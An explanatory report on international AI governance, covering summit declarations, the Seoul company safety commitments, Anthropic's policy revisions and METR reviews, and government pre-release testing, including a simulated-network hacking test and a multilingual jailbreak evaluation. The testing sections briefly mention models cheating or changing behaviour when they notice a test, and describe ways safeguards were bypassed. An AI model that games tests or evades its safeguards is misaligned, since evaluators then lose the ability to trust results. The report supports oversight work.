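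Summit declarations are closer to the model with a single policy, because every government endorses the same text. Adding reluctant governments may well weaken that text. Negotiators could avoid this by giving countries different duties. Countries with frontier developers might require tests before release, while others might agree to report incidents and to refuse to host developers that avoid the tests. But Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can arise when the purpose of an agreement is a common policy, such as a shared currency, and the same may be true of some technical standards.

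### What studies of treaties have found

*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013) tests whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues coded the features of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open. They then estimated the effect of each feature on ratification, holding the others constant.

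| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Financial or technical help for all members | +79% |
| Financial or technical help for developing countries | +648% |

Specific targets put countries off, as the trade-off predicts, but offers of help attracted far more countries than the targets drove away. This suggests that the host of an AI summit could ask for precise commitments and still attract many countries if it also offered something useful, such as training or access to computing power.

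The results on monitoring and enforcement are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions and counted weak ones the same as strict ones. Ratification also shows only that a country joined. The researchers had no data on treaties that negotiators had abandoned, and they thought they had probably underestimated how much specific targets deter countries from joining, because negotiators may weaken a text in advance to attract more members.

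In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' results and found that treaties outside trade and finance were mostly ineffective. One of the researchers told the magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. In a summary for Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that the team compared treaties with and without mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and only enforcement was associated with greater effectiveness.

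This is a bad sign for summit declarations, no matter how many countries sign them. It also fits the argument for clubs. Trade is one of the areas where treaties worked, and Gilligan points out that a country can set one tariff for members of an agreement and another for outsiders. Belfield proposes that governments do something similar with chips. But trade treaties differ from other treaties in many ways, so comparing the two can't show that the power to exclude outsiders made trade treaties work.

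The review leaves open whether the number of countries in a treaty matters. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a similar review, proposed comparing laws that bind a small group of countries with laws that bind almost 200. Hoffman mentions no such result in his summary. Even a clear difference between small and large treaties would be hard to interpret, because governments often choose large treaties for problems that are already difficult.

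### The case for more countries

Even if two countries have most of the computing power today, advocates of broad participation can object to an agreement between those two alone, because an agreement meant to last for decades has to cover developers that don't exist yet. Major economies are investing in their own AI infrastructure, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers. Better algorithms could also let smaller developers match what only the largest can do now. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a newer model overtakes it. In the second illustration, if the number of developers rose from 20 to 50 and each still had a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous release, the total risk would rise from 18 to about 39 per cent.

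One good reason to bring countries in before they have a frontier developer is that their governments have little to lose by accepting strict rules. Once a government has a national champion to protect, it may resist them. But a government that accepts rules before they affect any of its own companies may break its promise once they do. Early membership is more likely to help if the country also passes a law or trains inspectors.

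AI development could also move to places without rules. In Barrett's account of pollution, limits in some countries raise costs for their industries, and production shifts to countries without limits. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* cites research on a similar problem in forestry, where protecting one forest can push logging into another. Broad international collaboration generally reduced the damage that conservation policies pushed elsewhere. Some countries with capital, spare energy and flexible rules already want to build data centres large enough for frontier developers.

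The possibility that developers will relocate weakens the case for a two-country agreement but doesn't overturn it. In the first illustration, that agreement cut total risk by 45 per cent. If a fifth of the avoided risk reappeared in other countries, the cut would be 36 per cent. More than three-quarters of the avoided risk would have to reappear before the weak universal agreement reduced total risk by more. Moving is hard for a company that needs vast numbers of chips from a handful of suppliers, but much easier for a small team that modifies an open-weight model. The most useful additional members are therefore the countries where developers could realistically move.

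The last argument concerns consent. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no part in the major discussions of AI governance. About as many countries attended the New Delhi summit, so unless one of the figures is wrong, dozens of the 118 must have been there, though they may have had little influence. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models can lose practical control over standards and safeguards, and that the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer resources to respond. If others negotiated a bad agreement, people in these countries would bear much of the harm.

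Governments that had no say in a rule may also refuse to apply it. No other country can force them to inspect a data centre or investigate a developer, and an agreement that depends on its weakest member needs their active help. Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties work mainly through norms, which gives this argument some support because a government may be more likely to adopt a norm it helped to write. But they studied treaties in general and did not test whether taking part in the negotiations had this effect.

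Resentment is a particular danger for a chip club because countries that can't buy advanced chips would have a strong reason to pay for a rival supply. If they succeeded, the club could no longer use access to chips to persuade its members to follow the rules. Its founders could reduce that risk by publishing clear conditions for joining and helping poorer countries meet them. The club could then start small and grow without lowering its standards.

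## Safety promises by AI companies

A developer can promise to change its conduct without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made such promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary, but each company agreed to publish a document by a fixed date, so anyone can check whether it did.

### What the companies promised

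At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to produce safety frameworks on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists what companies must do in eight numbered paragraphs. The commitments center on thresholds, which are levels of risk that a company would find intolerable unless it took precautions. One threshold in Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or nuclear weapon.

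Having set its thresholds, a company promised to:

1. assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, to see how close they are to a threshold;
2. explain how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for instance by changing how the model behaves or guarding its weights;
3. continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold;
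4. not develop or deploy the model at all if no precaution can achieve that.

The companies also agreed to give staff responsibility and resources for this work, report publicly on their progress, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks.

These promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold information if publication would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, though it should share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. It may change its approach if it explains why.

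The promises apply only to frontier AI, so a developer whose open-weight model is six months behind the leaders could argue that the model is exempt, however dangerous it is.

| Home of company | Original signatories | Later signatories | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | 9 of 11 |
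| Canada | Cohere | | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | | 0 of 1 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | 1 of 2 |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax | 0 of 3 |

The hosts emphasised this geographical spread. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading companies from so many regions to agree to the same commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that eight of the 16 had already promised at Bletchley to give deeper access to their models before release, so Seoul doubled the number. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added the later signatories on 7 February 2025,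 three days before the Paris summit.

### How a promise could change a company's conduct

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, so companies need other reasons to keep them, such as protecting their reputation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Publishing a safety framework allows outsiders to assess it.

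A promise can also give safety staff more influence. If a company has publicly promised to run certain tests, a team that wants to delay a release by two weeks to finish them doesn't have to persuade managers again that testing is worth the delay. This helps only if someone on the safety staff has the authority to object. A deadline also helps, because journalists and the next summit's host know when to ask for the framework.

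The greatest potential benefit is that rivals could pause together. Suppose that pausing work on a dangerous model costs a company $10 billion if its competitors carry on, but only $2 billion if they pause too, and that the company values the added safety at $5 billion. Pausing alone would leave it $5 billion worse off, whereas a joint pause would leave it $3 billion better off. But in the Seoul commitments, each company promised to stop according to its own thresholds, whatever its competitors do, so a company could have to pause alone, when pausing is most expensive.

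An agreement that did link them might be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in California. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement among competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

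The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also do not oppose companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Seoul commitments seem acceptable by this standard, since each company decides for itself when to stop, but a summit that asked rivals to pause together might not be.

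Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case may make company lawyers more cautious about joint promises.

The slowdown plan also left out China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which objected that a framework without China "is not quite global". The objection is self-interested, but China's absence is also a practical problem because, in the example above, a company that joins a pause loses few customers only if the competitors who could take them join too.

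### Which frameworks the summit can take credit for

The publication dates are the best available test of whether Seoul made a difference.

| Date of first framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Naver (June), Magic (July) |
| February 2025, the month of the Paris summit | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) |
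| After the deadline | NVIDIA |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The summit clearly didn't prompt Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework, but it may have prompted Google DeepMind's. The company published its framework four days before the summit opened, so it may have wanted something to announce there. Without correspondence between the company and the organisers, there isn't enough evidence to credit the summit.

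Six of the nine later frameworks appeared in the same month as the deadline. If the companies had set their own schedules, the dates would probably have been more spread out. The Seoul summit therefore very likely affected when these companies published, and may be why some published at all.

The Seoul summit may only have led the large American companies to publish their safety frameworks earlier. A Californian law has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, so several of these companies would probably have had to write one within a year anyway. The law is a less convincing explanation for the frameworks from Naver in South Korea or G42 in the United Arab Emirates. But the law itself might have been different without the summit, because lawmakers drew on frameworks that companies had already published.

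Between the summit and December 2025, the share of the 20 signatories with a framework rose from 15 to 60 per cent. All 12 companies that METR lists as having a framework are signatories. Signing appears to have had a large effect, though some of the difference may reflect which companies chose to sign. Magic, an American start-up, published its policy about half a year before the British government listed it among the later signatories. Like the states that joined the IMF agreement after lifting their restrictions, it may have signed because it already complied.

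### Who has kept the promise

By the end of February 2025, 11 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, counting xAI's draft. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists NVIDIA among the companies without one, but NVIDIA had published its framework by the time of the later version, leaving eight signatories without one. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR didn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

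Little appears to have changed in 2026. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper for a conference in June, that eight signatories have still not kept their promise, including all three from China. Their figure comes from METR's December 2025 count, so it may miss a more recent framework. The longer a company waits, the harder it is to credit Seoul for anything it publishes, because laws now give it a stronger reason to publish. A company could also submit a framework to European regulators without publishing it, which would not fulfil its Seoul promise.

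The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, regularly grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three: xAI, which has a framework; Mistral, which signed at Seoul but had not published one; and DeepSeek, which never signed. Mistral came last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both had published frameworks in the same month. The grades cover far more than the Seoul promises, but they suggest that a framework by itself is weak evidence of how careful a company is.

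### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline with a document that leaves out most of what it promised. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So in December 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had published the core of what they had agreed to at Seoul.

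METR recorded only whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard was demanding, since nuclear engineers and airlines have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore do much better by adopting practices already in use, although combining them all in one company might be harder than adopting them separately.

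The researchers found some weaknesses in nearly all the frameworks. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. None scored above 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Precautions against loss of control were mostly plans for research. The final promise, to stop if the risk stays too high, means little if nobody can tell what level is too high.

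Many companies also wrote only that they "may consider" pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Several judged a model's risk relative to models that competitors had already released. If every company did that, each could relax its precautions because another had, and standards would fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

Governance had the largest gap between best and typical practice. The best practices combined scored 75 per cent, while the median was 20 per cent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. This undermines the idea that a public promise strengthens safety staff, because many companies' frameworks don't give anyone the job of insisting that the promise be kept.

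Like the scores for the White House promises, these scores measure what companies publish, not how they behave. Scoring also involved judgement, though the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

### How companies have revised their promises

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A company may have good reason to change a rule as it learns more about its models, but without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves the framework or weakens it.

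Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists it as version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had begun the practice in 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. In other words, it was unwilling to stop alone while its competitors continued. If the other companies' policies had not changed, this left five signatories with all three core elements.

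It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The signatories agreed that their approaches might change, provided they explained why, which Anthropic did. But the signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds. It is hard to see how a company can keep that commitment without being prepared to pause.

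In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also points out that the policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. If safety requires the second, stricter set of measures, a company that follows only the first falls short of its own standard. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since defended the revision as necessary for flexibility.

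The new version added regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic says it will work towards having outsiders review them in public. This replaced a firm promise that was hard to test with a softer one that produces evidence. But Anthropic can still change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. By November the policy had reached version 3.4.

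### Whether the frameworks govern what companies do

In at least one case, a framework appears to have changed how a company released a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the framework's threshold for weapons of mass destruction. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company therefore activated its next level of protection, which made the weights harder to steal and the safeguards harder to bypass. The Seoul text describes the same sequence. However, Anthropic's framework predates Seoul, so this case is evidence that frameworks can work but does not show that the summit had an effect.

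Companies can also fail to apply these safeguards consistently. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The danger was probably limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public. Still, the gap lasted 11 months, even though Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report.

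The most direct test so far is METR's review of another part of that report, on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as their best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

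If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the framework has not yet been tested on the hardest task, which is keeping more capable models safe, and safety will depend on it more as models improve. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review also has limits. METR worked only from the internal report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR is not a complete outsider, because it helped develop Anthropic's first policy, but its criticisms have not been lenient. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research.

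METR had much better access for its next study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. A threshold can't reliably trigger action if the company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether the same models have crossed it.

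Other outsiders can't settle the disagreement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy. The Seoul text allows this kind of secrecy, though it asks companies to share such details with trusted bodies.

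Anthropic is not representative of the other signatories. It has the highest scores and shows reviewers unpublished material, so its problems are likely to come to light. The absence of similar findings about Cohere or Naver may mean only that nobody has examined them as closely.

### What Chinese companies promised at home

None of the three Chinese signatories has published the framework it promised at Seoul, but Chinese companies have made other promises through Chinese institutions. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. An updated version, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, added five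 signatories and a pledge to do more to assess the risk of people misusing AI "in frontier fields".

These pledges cover important developers missing from the Seoul list, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba. Like the Seoul commitments, they emphasize testing throughout a model's life. But the passages that Zhang and colleagues describe do not require a company to publish thresholds or to stop if it cannot control a risk.

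The Seoul summit may have influenced the Chinese companies' pledges, which came seven months later, but the Chinese government is at least as likely a cause. It already required developers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment that dealt mostly with content. By early 2025 it had also listed AI security in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

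Compliance also seems weak among Chinese developers. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. Some Chinese companies may therefore be doing more safety testing than they disclose.

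The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework comes from a research laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework with "yellow lines" that would serve as early warnings and "red lines" that could lead a developer to restrict a model's development or release. They intended other developers to adopt it too. Neither organisation signed at Seoul, so the idea can evidently reach China without more Chinese signatures.

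### What the additional signatories contributed

Three of the companies already had frameworks, so signing could add little. The promise might have changed the conduct of the other 17, and the American companies among them did much more than the rest.

| Signatories | Number | Published a framework by December 2025 | Framework with thresholds and both halting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 3 | 3 | 3 |
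| Other American companies | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Companies outside the United States | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Inviting developers beyond the three leaders was worthwhile, since those developers produced all nine of the new frameworks. Meta's may matter most because the company had released powerful open-weight models and its framework includes conditions for stopping. Inviting companies from more countries produced less. Of the nine companies outside the United States, six signed but published no framework, and two of the three that published, Naver and Cohere, left out capability thresholds. The third, G42, included all the core elements, and no American law obviously explains why.

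The newcomers may also have good practices that the leaders lack. In SaferAI's assessment, Anthropic scored 34 per cent, but a company that adopted the best practices of all 12 companies assessed would have scored 54 per cent. With more frameworks, every company has more to copy, though SaferAI found that none had adopted all of its peers' best practices.

Broad membership has done less to help rival companies act together. In May 2024 the summit's hosts stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't control its risks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause because it could not count on its competitors to pause too. Zhipu, a Chinese company that had signed the summit promise, had no safety framework for carrying it out, so Anthropic had little reason to expect Zhipu to pause.

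## Government testing of AI models

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself whether its models are too dangerous. A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the company's judgment, and its experts on weapons and espionage may notice dangers that the company would miss. Since 2023 several governments have founded safety institutes to run such tests. The British and American institutes test some models before release.

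### From Bletchley to the safety institutes

Britain was arranging to test AI models before the first summit, held at Bletchley in November 2023. It set up a taskforce on frontier AI that spring, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States announced a similar institute during the summit and has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

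Britain would therefore probably have tested models even if nobody had come to Bletchley. The summit may have improved its access, since eight companies promised there to let governments examine their models more deeply before release. In an early account of its work, UK AISI reported that since the November summit it had built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams, published results for four large language models and carried out several pre-release tests. It had also begun joint testing with the American institute, and all of this work required only two governments and a few companies.

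The summits played a clearer part in bringing the institutes together. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) traces the Network to a statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024. The statement was an annex to the leaders' declaration, so only ten countries and the EU agreed to it. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. Without the Seoul summit, they might have kept working in pairs, as Britain and the United States already did.

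### How a pre-release test works

The British and American institutes have mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains how the American agreements work (NIST is the standards agency that CAISI belongs to). The Network has published advice on the testing itself in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A typical test goes roughly like this:

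1. The developer and the institute sign an agreement on access. The American agreements cover tests before and after release, and allow the government to run them in classified facilities.
2. The developer hands over the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would not reveal how much it knows about them.
3. The testers decide what to measure, choose their tasks, and adjust their instructions until the model performs as well as it can. A badly worded instruction can make a capable model look harmless.
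4. They run the tests and read the records for signs that something went wrong. The model may have cheated, for instance, or noticed that it was in a test and changed its behaviour.
5. They report to the developer in private, so that it can fix a weakness before attackers hear of it.
6. The developer decides what to change and whether to release the model.

Testers can easily spoil their results in the third step. If they keep rewording their instructions until the model does well on a set of questions, and then report its score on the same questions, part of the score reflects the rewording. The Network advises them to use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to adjust the instructions and to set the rest aside for the final score.

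Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with one whose protections had failed, but not how well the released product resists misuse. Testers need a second round with the safeguards switched on to measure that. Whatever they find, the company still decides whether to release the model, because the agreement is voluntary. NIST describes the product improvements that follow testing as voluntary too.

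### Safeguards that changed after a test

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts studied the product before its release and later tested the released version. They found two new security flaws. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but after more work they demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites where the user had logged in.

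OpenAI says it worked with the testers to resolve such vulnerabilities quickly, and that joint work with the two governments strengthened its protections against biological misuse. This claim reaches the fifth rung of the ladder of results, the behaviour of a deployed system, which few other summit-related claims do. However, the testers seem to have found the flaws after the product was on sale, so early access did not keep users from being exposed to them. The account also comes from a company that gains by appearing cooperative, although admitting to a serious flaw does little for its reputation.

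In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some companies protected their models much better than others.

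It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is due to the institute, because developers have their own reasons to make their safeguards harder to beat and do their own testing. Better evidence would be a list of the weaknesses AISI reported to each company, showing which ones were fixed by the time of release. Security is a fair reason to delay publishing it, but a weaker one once the company has fixed the flaws.

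### The scale of testing in 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The US government's access to models thus depends on national policy and the willingness of five companies, and much less on what other governments sign at a summit. The number of evaluations also does not show how many led a developer to change anything.

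AISI published its most striking results so far on 1 December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network had modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI asked three OpenAI models to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times.

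| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some news reports gave 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those figures must describe a single fast run, because the median was about three times as high.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI system was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that experts had spent five months building the simulation and expected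 it to last much longer.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI told reporters that AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the company then released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. Users who want wider access have to pass an extra security review. OpenAI may have added these measures because of AISI's findings, but it did not say so, and it may have planned them already.

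The results could reduce harm even if OpenAI changed nothing. The cyber security centre used them to urge British organisations to redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, patch flaws within hours and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. A hospital in Peru can follow the same advice, even though Peru has no part in AISI's work. Published test results are close to Barrett's "single best effort", because one competent institute can produce them for everyone.

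### The Network's members and absentees

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All of them had taken part at Bletchley. They founded the Network in November 2024 and were still its only members in July 2026, although the number of countries endorsing a summit declaration had risen to 90 in the meantime. The summits' growth after Bletchley has therefore not added any institutes to the group that does the testing.

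China is absent from the Network, despite its leading developers. India, the host of the 2026 summit, and Switzerland, the host of the next one, are also absent. An evaluator in Beijing may learn from the Network's publications but has no say in what the Network tests.

In December 2025, the members renamed the group, which had been called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and Britain became the coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", but better measurement can also improve safety.

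Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) sensibly proposed that the Network take on urgent safety problems that suit the institutes' skills and that they can solve better together than separately. By that rule, ten institutes should look for risks that one institute would overlook, rather than each repeat the same English-language test.

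In their first joint exercise, a trial, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The network said it wanted to find out where its members' methods differed, not to produce new safety results. The second exercise suited a group of countries much better.

### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore led an exercise in which institutes from eight countries and the EU examined how much models' safeguards weaken outside English. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages.

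The institutes began with 699 English prompts from three collections. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models could tell them from harmful ones. The institutes then produced over 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results.

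Singapore's institute gave both models the prompts. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and then human graders who knew the language did the same. An acceptable answer was relevant and did not enable harm. Where the human and automated grades differed, the researchers used the human grade.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, but the result for every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The two models' averages differed by 11.4 percentage points, so the choice of model affected a user's safety about as much as the choice of language.

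Some results were much poorer than the averages. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. English did not always score highest. On privacy, the best other language scored about 8 per cent higher than English for one model and about 14 per cent higher for the other.

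The automated grader was often wrong too, and its errors varied by language.

| Language | Disagreement between human and automated graders | Problems in the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Only about half acceptable on jailbreaking for at least one model |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Invented or meaningless text; warnings followed by harmful help |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Warnings followed by harmful help |
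| Farsi | 8.9% | Invented or meaningless text |
| French | 8.3% | Indirect refusals, which are politer in French |
| Korean | 6.7% | Only about half acceptable on jailbreaking for at least one model |
| Swahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points |
| Malay | 5% or less | Mixed in similar languages |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Mixed in similar languages |
| English | 5% or less | Weak on privacy |

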